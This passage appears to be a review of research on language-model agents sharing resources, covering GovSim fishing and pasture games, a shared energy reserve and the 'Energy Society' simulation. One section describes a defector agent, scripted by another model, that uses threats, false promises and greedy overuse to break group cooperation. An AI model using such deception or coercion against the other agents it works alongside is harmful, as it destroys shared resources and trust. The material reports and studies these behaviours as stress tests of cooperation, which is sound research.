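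GPT-4o's record of eight runs out of fifteen is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent, so the order of the top three models means little. The models were also uneven across scenarios, which the averages don't show. Claude-3 Opus sustained the pasture in four runs out of five but lost the river in the first month every time, although the two scenarios use the same numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only fish, instead of both sheep and grass. That doesn't explain why Claude-3 Opus did better with sheep than with fish.

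A lake can also survive because the agents fish too little. The lake survived every run with both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught an average of 109 tons each, while GPT-4o's caught only 71.

### The effect of talking

Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models with a survival rate above 10 percent. Without it, the percentage of catches that exceeded an equal share of the sustainable yield rose by about 22 points. But the resource lasted only about one month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

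The two results are compatible because this measure counts a catch of 11 tons the same as one of 40, and a group can make up for a large catch with a small one later. GPT-4o's lake lasted all twelve months without conversation, even though nearly a third of the catches were too large. Conversation made more difference to its river, which lasted 2.4 months without it and 9.2 with it.

In most conversations the agents agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable one. They were rarely harsh with one another. When GPT-4-turbo classified the messages, about 1 percent fell into the category that covered both punishment and excuses. Agents in this fishery can complain about an agent that overfishes but cannot fine or exclude it.

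### Universalization

Universalization is the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues applied it by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, a warning that the lake will shrink next month if everyone catches more than *F* tons. The program fills in *F*, which is 10 when the lake is full.

With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent gathered 29 more units. Claude-3 Haiku, which had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, now kept it alive in all five, with 109 tons per agent. Llama-3-70B went from zero to five successful runs with both the lake and the river, but it still destroyed the pasture in the first month every time.

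The sentence combines a moral idea, a forecast and a number, and the number seems to account for most of its effect. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer, smaller models and also tried other kinds of moral and social reasoning. Universalization helped again, but mainly because of the numerical instruction. Prompts with an explicit number consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

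The original results already suggested this. GPT-4o never depleted the lake even without the sentence, but adding it raised the average catch from 71 tons to 117. A reminder to think of others is unlikely to make agents fish more, but a cautious agent that sees the figure of 10 tons knows it can safely take that much. All five agents also see the same number before the first harvest, when they cannot yet talk, so they can coordinate without communicating if each treats it as the right catch.

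Newer models may have less need for an explicit numerical limit. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

An agent that can calculate the consequences doesn't need the hint. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes an algorithm for agents that learn by trial and error, tested in a copy of the fishery. The algorithm learned one catch for all five agents, and each ended the year with the full 120 tons. When the agents instead learned from a shared team reward, the lake also lasted, but they caught 113 tons on average and split the fish unequally. Kant-Q's perfect score is partly due to its assumption that all agents take the same action, which means that, as with Gallego's shared programs, no agent can defect.

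### Poor forecasting or selfishness?

Piatti and colleagues argue that the collapses happen because the models don't work out how large catches will affect the group over time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats this explanation and cites a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a resource better than short-sighted ones. The rival explanation is that the models recognize the risk but still overfish to increase their own catches.

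To support their view, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems. The models had to predict next month's stock, choose a catch on their own, and work out the largest sustainable catch, once with the hint that everyone catches the same amount and once without it. Models with higher scores also sustained the resource for longer. Scores on choosing a catch were the best predictor, accounting for 92 percent of the variation in survival time. But agents make the same choice in the game itself, and a selfish model would fail this task just as a short-sighted one would. The sustainable-catch calculations are better evidence. Scores on them accounted for 76 percent of the variation with the hint and 82 percent without it. However, stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't prove that forecasting prevents collapse.

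Some of the failures look like mistakes by fair-minded agents. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery three times per model, and the models from the original study passed or failed as before. They also added GPT-4o-mini, whose five agents caught exactly 20 tons each in the first month of every run. The agents had apparently divided the whole 100-ton stock equally instead of only the part that would grow back. A selfish agent could have asked for all 100 tons. With the universalization sentence, each agent took 10 tons every month and reached the maximum of 120.

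The forecasting explanation fits Llama-3-70B poorly. The model solved all the fishery problems that included the hint and 76 percent of those without it. Yet when asked to choose a catch, it picked a sustainable one only 4 percent of the time, and its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude-3 Opus likewise got nearly all the sustainable limits right in the pollution scenario and still lost every river immediately. Both models could find the limit when asked, but failed to work it out, or to act on it, when nobody asked. Llama-3-70B did hold back at the lake once it was given the number, which suggests that it wasn't trying to take as much as possible, though it may simply have treated the number as an instruction.

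The wording of the task also affects the results, which neither explanation predicts. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematical structure of the problem but recast it as keeping a shared house free of rubbish. Eight of eleven models kept the house liveable in every run, although only three of the eleven had saved the lake. If the models had emptied the lake because they couldn't do the sums, they should have failed with the house too. Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Alternatively, the models may simply do a lot of whatever the task is, which would empty a lake but clean a house.

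Agents could also empty the lake because they fear that the others will overfish. If an agent expects the other four to ask for 100 tons each, asking for 10 gets it no more than 10, while asking for 100 gets it about 20. So an agent may ask for 100 without being especially greedy, and its forecast may be right. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Scene* that this happens when agents try to predict one another. They ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and compared several ways of prompting the agents to reason, with 50 games per scenario. They measured how much of the twelve months the resource lasted on average.

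| Reasoning method | Fishery | All three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction of others (ReAct) | 46.5% | 26.5% |
| Predict others' next moves (Classic ToM) | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| Infer others' intentions (ProAgent) | 29.2% | 16.4% |
| Test hypotheses about others' strategies (HypMinds) | 80.7% | 46.5% |
| Work out a division of the resource (Theory of Scene) | 99.0% | 85.2% |

With ProAgent, the river lasted only one month in all 50 games, which fits their argument. The other two prediction methods did better than no prediction, so thinking about the other agents isn't harmful in itself. The agents did best when prompted to consider whether they were drawing on the same stock and how to divide it. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step about whether the stock was shared, the agents divided the lake's full capacity, much as GPT-4o-mini had split 20 tons equally, and the resource collapsed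 sooner.

Results from newer models also weaken the original claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. Silverio et al. report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason step by step, does so. Van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models beat general ones of similar size. These results fit better with poor forecasting as the cause of collapse than with selfishness, because there is no obvious reason why training a model to reason would make it care more about other agents.

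Most of these collapses probably happen because the agents don't think ahead unless prompted. GovSim can't separate this explanation from selfishness, because when the game lasts twelve months and the others hold back too, even a selfish agent that thinks ahead has reason to hold back. One test is to instruct the agents to maximise the group's total catch. If they still empty the lake, selfishness can't be the reason. Another is to use a shorter game, such as the two-round lake described earlier, and list every payoff in the prompt. Taking 20 in that game always gives an agent a higher payoff than taking 10, so a selfish agent with perfect foresight overfishes, while one that cares about the group's total does not.

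### How few defectors it takes

A group that has learned restraint may not be able to sustain it if one member shows none. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents run the resource for three months and then added a newcomer. They told the newcomer in its prompt that it didn't care whether any fish were left and that "you just want to make money". The survival rate across the three scenarios fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and equality from 94 to 72 percent.

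The fishery's lake survived every run, but the pasture and the river never did. In an example fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others objected. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the prompt for the four original agents also changed to describe them as locals who care about their village.

Some defectors overfish without being told to be greedy. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini, which starts by taking too much, with DeepSeek-V3, which sustains the lake when all five agents run on it. With one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake survived in all three runs. With two it survived in one run, and with three or four it never did.

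The GPT-4o-mini agents were open to persuasion. In one conversation, an agent that had taken 20 tons agreed to stick to 10 if everyone else did. Taking 10 tons each is safe only when the lake is full. After overfishing, the group has to take less than its own norm for a while, and DeepSeek-V3 agents did so when necessary. Good partners don't always prevent collapse. In groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the fishery collapsed in every run, after 3.7 months on average.

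Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested a defector that the other agents could not persuade to cooperate. In a group of four, one agent followed a plan written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which revised the plan after every round to keep the agent defecting. The plans covered six kinds of defection, from open greed and threats to false promises and panic buying. Without a defector, groups running on GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had perfect results, with 120 tons per agent and no overfishing. With a defector, the survival rate fell from 100 to 20 percent for GPT-5-mini and to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, and the average catch dropped to 55 and 48 tons.

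One agent in four can thus ruin most groups if it is determined, while Piatti and colleagues' newcomer, one in five, never ruined the lake. The groups ran on different models, but persistence probably explains much of the difference. The newcomer was free to change its approach, whereas the prompt for the greedy agent in the later study ruled out compromise and made rapid depletion one of its aims. The later experiment therefore tests the group's defences and is not evidence that models act against their partners without such instructions.

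The speed of collapse also depended on the type of defection. Agents that were openly greedy or grabbed first destroyed the resource fastest, and those that made false promises took longer. Punishing agents took the longest because they cooperated until another agent broke the rules. In a sample plan, the punishing agent warns everyone not to exceed 8 tons, and after the first violation it permanently takes 40 tons every month. In theory, such a threat can sustain cooperation between selfish players, but carrying it out ruins the agents that followed the rules as well as those that broke them.

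The group can keep the lake from collapsing even if one agent overfishes. In a sample greedy plan, the defector takes 25 tons a month. If the other three keep taking 10 tons each, the lake is empty in the fourth month under GovSim's usual settings. If they cut back to 8 tons each, the group takes 49 tons and the lake refills every month. Each of the three would then end the year with 96 tons, far more than the average catch in the groups that collapsed, but the defector would get 300. Without the fines or expulsion that Rehm's version of the fishery adds, the group can save the lake only by letting the defector keep the larger catch.

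## An energy reserve drained by agents that depend on it

An agent that keeps overfishing in GovSim can end the year richer than its neighbours, but in the energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied in July 2026, overuse left the whole group worse off. Four copies of one model shared the reserve and could not communicate. When it refilled too slowly to meet their demand, they drained it and had to do without it for the rest of the run. The researchers call this self-defeating and argue that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds, which makes the agents look impatient.

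### How the reserve refills

Each agent plays a small electricity producer with a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and a demand of 10 kWh by night. It can store the surplus in its own battery or contribute some of it to the reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. It then uses its battery and requests any remaining shortfall from the reserve. An agent that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off is 2.75 kWh short each night, so if all four do this, they are 11 kWh short together. If the reserve holds less than the agents request, each gets the same fraction of its request, and the public grid supplies the rest at a high price.

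No agent can go out of operation here. The 7 kWh of demand that an agent can't switch off is less than its daily surplus, so the agent could meet it without the reserve. The survival pressure comes only from the prompt's goal of operational continuity, which includes limiting how much grid power the agent uses and how much demand it switches off.

Each day the reserve gains

inflow = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*),

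where *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* is its regeneration rate. Inflow is zero when the reserve is full or empty and peaks at *rK*/4 when it is half full. Capacity starts at *κ* = 60 kWh and shrinks with heavy use, so the peak yield at the start is *rκ*/4. With *r* = 0.611, that is 0.611 × 60 / 4 = 9.17 kWh a day. Inflow falls to 6.9 kWh when the reserve holds 15 kWh and to 2.8 when it holds 5. Once it is empty, only contributions from the agents can restart it.

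The demand-to-yield ratio *ρ* is the agents' demand divided by this peak. A demand of 11 kWh and a yield of 9.17 kWh give *ρ* = 1.2. The researchers also created ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 by changing only *r*, so the agents had more than enough energy at 0.8, exactly enough at 1.0 and too little at 1.1 and 1.2. Even at 1.2 the shortfall is mild, and the agents could close it if each cut about 0.46 kWh from its 3 kWh of flexible demand.

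The main measure is the reserve gap, which shows how far the reserve falls below the half-full level where it refills fastest:

*R*gap = (1/*T*) Σ max(0, *K*/2 − *S*) / (*K*/2).

The sum runs over all *T* rounds, with *S* measured at the end of each night. If the half-full level is 30 kWh, a reserve that always holds 15 kWh has a gap of 0.5, and so does one that stays above 30 kWh for half the run and is empty for the other half.

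### Results at each level of scarcity

The researchers tested three models. Each run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of the same model. They ran each model ten times in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs across the three models. Four conditions covered the different ratios. The fifth kept *ρ* at 1.2 but raised both the regeneration rate, to 0.90, and the demand, to 16.2 kWh. The sixth repeated the original *ρ* = 1.2 condition with the models set to reason for longer. The table shows the average reserve gaps.

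| Model | *ρ* = 0.8 | *ρ* = 1.0 | *ρ* = 1.1 | *ρ* = 1.2 | 1.2, fast renewal | 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

For each model, every run at *ρ* = 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the effect of scarcity. The fast-renewal condition also rules out slow regeneration as the cause. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot, while the changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be due to chance.

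At *ρ* = 1.2, the reserve was almost completely drained in 29 of the 30 runs with the usual amount of reasoning. On average, this happened after about 14 rounds with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT. The groups bought between 93 and 99 percent of their grid power in the second half of the run. Grok's agents had to buy 28 kWh in total, compared with 0.5 kWh at *ρ* = 1.0.

Grok's agents must also have switched off a lot of demand. Once the reserve was empty, the four were together 11 kWh short each night for about ten nights, far more than they bought. They could have avoided the shortage by switching off a total of less than 2 kWh a night from the beginning.

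### What a planner and selfish optimisers would do

People often describe this kind of depletion as rational for each user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, discusses a fleet of grid-management agents that share a reservoir or power line, and calls each agent's extraction "individually rational". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this assumption by computing two benchmarks for their own reserve.

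Both benchmarks count each kWh of grid power as a cost of 1 and each kWh switched off as a cost of ½. A cost *t* rounds away is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a discount factor that makes later costs count less. The social planner chooses a single policy for all four agents to minimise their total cost. Under open access, each agent minimises only its own cost, and the calculation searches for a state in which no agent can reduce its cost much by changing its policy alone.

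A simplified calculation shows how the discount factor *γ* affects whether restraint benefits the group. At *ρ* = 1.2, if every agent takes what it needs, the reserve runs dry in round 14, and from then on each agent pays 2.75 a night for grid power. If all four share the restraint from the start, each switches off 0.46 kWh at a cost of 0.23 a night. The group does better with restraint if 2.75*γ*¹⁴ > 0.23, which holds when *γ* is above about 0.84.

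An agent that expects no help from the others must switch off the missing 1.83 kWh by itself, at a cost of 0.92 a night. This is still better than losing the reserve if *γ* is above about 0.92. The study's open-access benchmark changes at roughly the same point, as its reserve gaps show:

| Condition | *γ* = 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
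| *ρ* = 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| *ρ* = 1.2, fast renewal | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The planner preserves the reserve in both ordinary shortage conditions, even at a discount factor of 0.90, so the agents could have avoided the depletion. At 0.95, the selfish optimisers preserve it too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that selfishness alone does not explain the outcome, and that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. In the ordinary shortage conditions, GPT's gaps match a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's about 0.90. The researchers don't claim that the models contain such a number, and they add that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

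### A simpler rule that fits Grok

Suppose an agent stores its whole surplus, contributes nothing, switches nothing off and requests exactly what it still needs. It never considers the future at all. Putting this rule into the study's equations gives the following reserve gaps:

| Condition | Simple rule | Grok-4.3 | Open access, *γ* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *ρ* = 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
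| *ρ* = 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| *ρ* = 1.2, fast renewal | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The rule fits Grok in all four conditions. It also predicts that requests over the first twelve rounds will average 1.11 times the peak yield at *ρ* = 1.2, which matches what Grok's agents requested. Impatience fits only the first three conditions. With fast renewal, an optimiser with a discount factor of 0.90 mostly preserves the reserve, but Grok drained it sooner than in any other condition. The most likely explanation is that Grok's agents did what the prompt asked each night and ignored the reserve until it was nearly gone. They then adapted, since they bought only 28 kWh from the grid and the rule would have made them buy about 110.

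By the same calculation, agents that follow the rule leave no gap at *ρ* = 1.0, where there is no shortage, because inflow roughly keeps up with what they take. A gap of zero there is therefore no evidence that the agents were taking care of the reserve. By round 24 the reserve would be barely above the half-full level and still falling, because wear slowly reduces its capacity. A run only a few rounds longer would probably have shown a gap even without a shortage.

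GPT and Gemini had smaller gaps than the rule predicts, and their gaps varied from run to run. Gemini's agents requested 1.48 times the peak yield in the first twelve rounds, more than Grok's, yet emptied the reserve later, presumably because they also contributed more. Impatience does not easily explain these models' behaviour either. Both had gaps of 0.630 with fast renewal, more than three times the gap of the optimiser with a discount factor of 0.90, so no single discount factor fits either model throughout. Gemini also improved with more reasoning, which suggests that poor planning caused much of its overuse, because thinking for longer gives an agent no obvious reason to care more about the future.

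Other tests don't show that language models are generally impatient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured discount rates three to eight times lower than people's, though the models' preferences changed with the context. They also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the few that nearly always chose the payment that would arrive in time. This is only weak evidence about the energy agents, because answering a question about money is different from managing a reserve, but it makes a fixed impatience less likely.

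### No end date and no history

The agents are told in the prompt to keep going "for as long as the run lasts", but not how long that is. As in the repeated herder game, a chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. A discount factor of 0.90 corresponds to ten expected rounds and one of 0.95 to twenty, so an agent that cares equally about every round but expects only about ten would behave like the optimiser at 0.90. The runs lasted 24 rounds, so such an agent would have underestimated their length.

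Models respond to information about the future in their prompts, but not all in the same way. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models cooperated more in a repeated donation game when the discount factor was higher. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini always defected when a game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. Telling the energy agents that they had 24 rounds would show how much of their overuse came from not knowing the number of rounds.

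The agents also had no record of earlier rounds. They saw the current reserve and the expected inflow, but not whether these were rising or falling or what the others had taken. This rules out most strategies that selfish players use to sustain cooperation. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, calculated how many identical fishers could keep to an agreement to preserve a stock that regrows much like the energy reserve. In one example with slow growth and cheap fishing, the limit was 2 fishers at a discount factor of 0.90, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. These limits assume that the others notice cheating after one round and respond by fishing the stock down. The four agents could not make that threat because they had no memory of the previous night.

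A longer memory might not help language models, though. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history agents could see in repeated social dilemmas, from none to 80 rounds, and reports that seeing more history weakened their intention to cooperate. Agents in that experiment saw what every player had done. A record of only the reserve's level would let agents see a decline without showing them whom to retaliate against.

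### How far the open-access benchmark can be trusted

The claim that selfish optimisers would preserve the reserve depends on which strategies the benchmark allows. Each optimiser chooses what fraction of its surplus to contribute, what fraction of its flexible demand to switch off and what fraction of its remaining need to request, and it keeps these fractions forever, whatever happens to the reserve. The language models, by contrast, could change their behaviour every round.

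This restriction makes losing the reserve more costly. An optimiser that switches nothing off while the reserve is full must also switch nothing off once it is empty, and pay 2.75 a night for grid power. An agent free to adapt would instead switch off 2.75 kWh of flexible demand, at a cost of 1.38. With this lower penalty, the discount factor above which an agent does better to save the reserve on its own rises from about 0.92 to between 0.96 and 0.97, depending on when it begins. At 0.95, which the study treats as patient, a selfish agent that expects the other three to take all they need would then do better to join them in draining the reserve. The agent's expectations of the others would matter as much as its patience, as they do for an agent in GovSim that fears the rest will overfish.

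Economic theory gives another reason to be cautious about fixed plans. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two users of one fish stock, each of whom takes account of the other's catch. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) compares two versions of this game. If both users commit in advance to a complete plan, they reach the efficient outcome, although each is selfish. If they choose each catch after seeing the current stock, they overfish, because any fish one user leaves raises the stock and leads the other to catch more, so the user who held back gets only part of the benefit.

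Whether users commit to a plan or react to the stock can decide whether the stock survives. In Amir and Nannerup's model, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a stock that grows by 8 percent a round before catches, the stock still grows by about 2.6 percent a round after catches if users commit to plans, but shrinks by about 2.3 percent if they react to the stock. The energy benchmark resembles the committed version, whereas the language models saw the reserve before every decision. The comparison is limited because fishers in the model always want more fish, while the energy agents want only enough energy to cover their demand. Users who react to the stock can also use too little of it, as Dutta and Sundaram (1993) showed in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, although they always end up with less than they could have had by cooperating.

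The benchmark is also only an approximate equilibrium. The search stops when it finds no change of policy that improves an agent's result by more than 5 percent. At a discount factor of 0.95, that is about the gain from skipping one night of restraint, so the tolerance is small. A bigger concern is that the search may miss a better policy, or find only one of several equilibria. The planner benchmark does not have this problem, because one policy that preserves the reserve is enough to show that depletion was avoidable, and the planner found one.

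### Did the agents understand the reserve?

The prompt describes the inflow as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", but omits that inflow also falls to zero as the reserve empties. An agent that took this description literally would expect a nearly empty reserve to refill fastest, and would see little harm in drawing it down. The prompt does warn that heavy use lowers future capacity, but this is the smaller danger. At *ρ* = 1.2 the groups lost between 5 and 7 of their 60 kWh of capacity, whereas they lost the entire inflow when the reserve was empty. The agents saw the correct inflow figure for the current round, but they had no history, so they could not see that it was falling.

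People also misjudge such resources when nobody else is using them. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. On average, they reduced their stocks to 15 percent below the best level. *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* reports that most people who managed a resource alone were also far from the best strategy, and that their performance depended partly on how well they had understood the instructions.

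Human groups can nevertheless preserve a resource without talking. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) describes a foraging game in which LLM groups used up everything before step 250. Human groups lasted 1,000 steps, even with slower regrowth, and did about as well without communication as with it. Language models may need help working out a fair share. When Yuan and colleagues prompted silent agents in GovSim to divide the resource, without asking them to be more patient, the total harvest was 400, compared with 207 when the prompt asked agents to predict one another.

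Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not run a test with only one agent, which would have the reserve to itself and have to meet the whole demand of 11 kWh. If that agent also drained the reserve, rivalry could not be the reason. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that inflow falls when the reserve is nearly empty would then show whether the agent had misunderstood this or was impatient, since an agent that cares little about later rounds would keep draining the reserve.

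## The Energy Society, where thinking costs energy

In *The Energy Society*, a simulation that Lucas Hansen, Filippo Tonini and colleagues published in July 2026, agents use up energy by thinking and shut down when they run out.

In this society, five agents earn energy by answering exam questions. New questions arrive every day no matter how many were answered the day before, so there is no shared stock to overuse, and an agent that looks after itself does the others little harm. Individual and group interests conflict because some agents can't earn as much energy as they use, and the rest have to decide whether to support them.

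### A day in the simulation

A run lasts up to 30 days. Each morning the program draws four easy, four medium and four hard jobs, each a multiple-choice question from one of 13 academic disciplines. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and a wrong one earns nothing. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward.

Each day starts with a discussion. Every active agent recommends an action for each of the five agents, including itself, and gives a short reason. Each agent then decides alone whether to attempt a job, donate energy to another agent or stay idle, which uses 10 units of energy. It can read the questions before choosing, but sees the possible answers only after committing to a job. It also sees a record of its own last ten days and the size, energy and recent actions of the others. When an agent's energy reaches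 zero, it shuts down, and only a donation can restart it.

Agents pay for every token (a word or piece of a word) that they generate in discussing, deciding and answering. The cost is

*C* = *k* · *T* · *S*^*α*,

where *T* is the number of tokens, *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters, *k* is 0.015 and *α* is normally 0.5. The last term is then the square root of the size. For a model of size 4, 10,000 tokens cost 0.015 × 10,000 × 2 = 300 units, and for a model of size 9 they cost 0.015 × 10,000 × 3 = 450. This is what each would gain or lose on a day when it used 10,000 tokens and answered correctly:

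| Model size | Cost | Easy job (200) | Medium job (500) | Hard job (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | −100 | +200 | +500 |
| 9 | 450 | −250 | +50 | +350 |

At this rate of thinking, the smaller model must get 38 percent of hard jobs right to break even, and the larger one 56 percent. In practice the gap was wider, because the larger models also used more tokens. The reported energy use implies about 10,000 tokens a day for the model of size 9, compared with 3,500 to 4,700 for the models of size 4.

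The size penalty is within the range of real measurements. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 70 times as many parameters used 7.3 times as much energy per token, compared with the 8.4 times that a square-root rule would give. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy use rises more steeply, nearly in proportion to size, which would make the simulation's penalty mild.

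### One's own energy or everyone's

The prompt always gives survival, meaning staying active, as the agent's primary motivation. It then tells the agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive version, or "the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined" in the cooperative version. Each version had five runs, and both offered the same jobs. Each pair of figures in the table lists the competitive version first.

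| Model | Size | Days active | Energy earned per unit spent | Donations, % of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 / 23.8 | 1.39 / 0.71 | 0 / 29 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.13 / 0.91 | 0 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 / 28.8 | 1.42 / 0.86 | 0 / 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 / 19.2 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0 / 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 / 10.4 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0 / 0 |

When agents sought energy for themselves, the three small models survived every run and earned more energy than they used. The two larger models ran out of energy every time, and no agent donated any to restart them.

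When agents pursued the group's total, they made about 13 donations per run, nearly all to the two larger models. Both stayed active longer but still shut down at least once in every run. Two of the donors now shut down too, Gemma4-E4B in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. No agent earned as much as it spent.

Hansen and colleagues describe this as cooperation turning into self-sacrifice. The donors did risk their own operation, even though the prompt ranked survival first. But they had also been told to maximise the group's energy, so their generosity is evidence of how they weighed two instructions rather than of any existing concern for one another. The wording of instructions can matter a great deal. One added sentence strongly affected whether Rehm's agents were willing to vote for their own removal. It is also unclear whether the donors knew they were about to shut down or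 misjudged how much energy they could spare.

Telling agents to serve the group doesn't always work, even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that others could send without giving anything up. Although they were told to maximise the group's success, some of the eight models withheld information. Some groups achieved less than 20 percent of the possible result, while others reached about 80 percent.

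### Why helping reduced what the group earned

The ratio of earnings to spending exaggerates the damage. It leaves out donations received and appears to count donations made as spending, so a gift lowers the donor's ratio without raising the recipient's, even though the group's total energy doesn't change.

Income from jobs is a fairer measure. Multiplying each agent's average days active, daily spending and earnings ratio gives a rough estimate of it, which appears here with three measures of survival:

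| Measure, average per run | Own energy | Group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Energy earned from jobs (estimate) | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| Agents that never shut down, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Days active, all agents combined, out of 150 | 109 | 112 |
| Days active, shortest-lived model | 5.2 | 10.4 |

The cooperative groups earned about a fifth less than the competitive ones, although their goal was to have more energy in total. But their members were active for three more days between them, and the active days were distributed more equally. The cooperative version would therefore rank higher on a welfare measure that gives priority to the worst-off member, and lower on one based on output.

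Output fell because the donations went to the agents that made the worst use of them. On its own, Qwen3.5-9B used about 450 units of energy a day and earned back 38 percent, so the group lost about 280 units for each day that model was active. Gemma4-E4B gained about 50 units a day, so it would have had to work for nearly six days to cover one day of the larger model's activity. The smaller model also couldn't work on days when it donated, because agents can take only one action a day. When a donor gave away too much and shut down, the group lost one of the few members that earned more than they used.

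At these rates, leaving the larger models switched off would have maximised total energy. The agents had the information to work this out, since they could see one another's recent results. Hansen and colleagues think the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. The donors may have assumed that a larger model would earn more, or they may have taken the instruction about survival to cover everyone. If they were trying to keep everyone going, the donations partly succeeded, because they doubled the weakest member's active time.

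Sacrifice works better when the group gains more than the individual gives up. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents could move between blocks and the collective reward depended on how crowded each block was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models consistently reached the best possible result for the group. Gemini's agents explained, correctly, that a small loss to themselves was a big gain for everyone. The donors in the Energy Society had a similar motive but were wrong about the benefit.

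### What changed in the variants

Hansen and colleagues repeated both versions, changing one feature at a time. The estimates in the last column are as rough as those above, so differences of one or two thousand units mean little. Each pair again lists the competitive version first.

| Variant | Days active, all agents combined | Energy earned from jobs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 109 / 112 | 18,000 / 14,000 |
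| No size penalty | 150 / 150 | 28,000 / 26,000 |
| No discussion | 133 / 143 | 21,000 / 23,000 |
| No memory | 117 / 116 | 20,000 / 15,000 |
| Six jobs a day instead of twelve | 106 / 108 | 16,000 / 15,000 |

With *α* set to 0, there is no size penalty, and every model uses 150 units of energy per 10,000 tokens. All five agents then survived every run and gained more energy than they used, and nobody donated, even when told to maximise the total. Agents apparently saw donations as a way to restart others, not to share wealth. But the change also halved the energy small models used per token, so it made energy plentiful for everyone instead of only removing the disadvantage of size. Using the same average rate for all models would have been a cleaner test.

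The agents in this variant also didn't adjust how much they thought to the energy it used. In the competitive version, each model used about the same number of tokens per day as in the baseline, within roughly 6 percent, although the energy charge per token was half as large for the small models and two thirds lower for the largest. The charge determined which agents survived, but it didn't lead them to think less. Other agents also struggle to manage a budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens before finishing their task, while one handed in a partial answer with nearly 4.95 million left.

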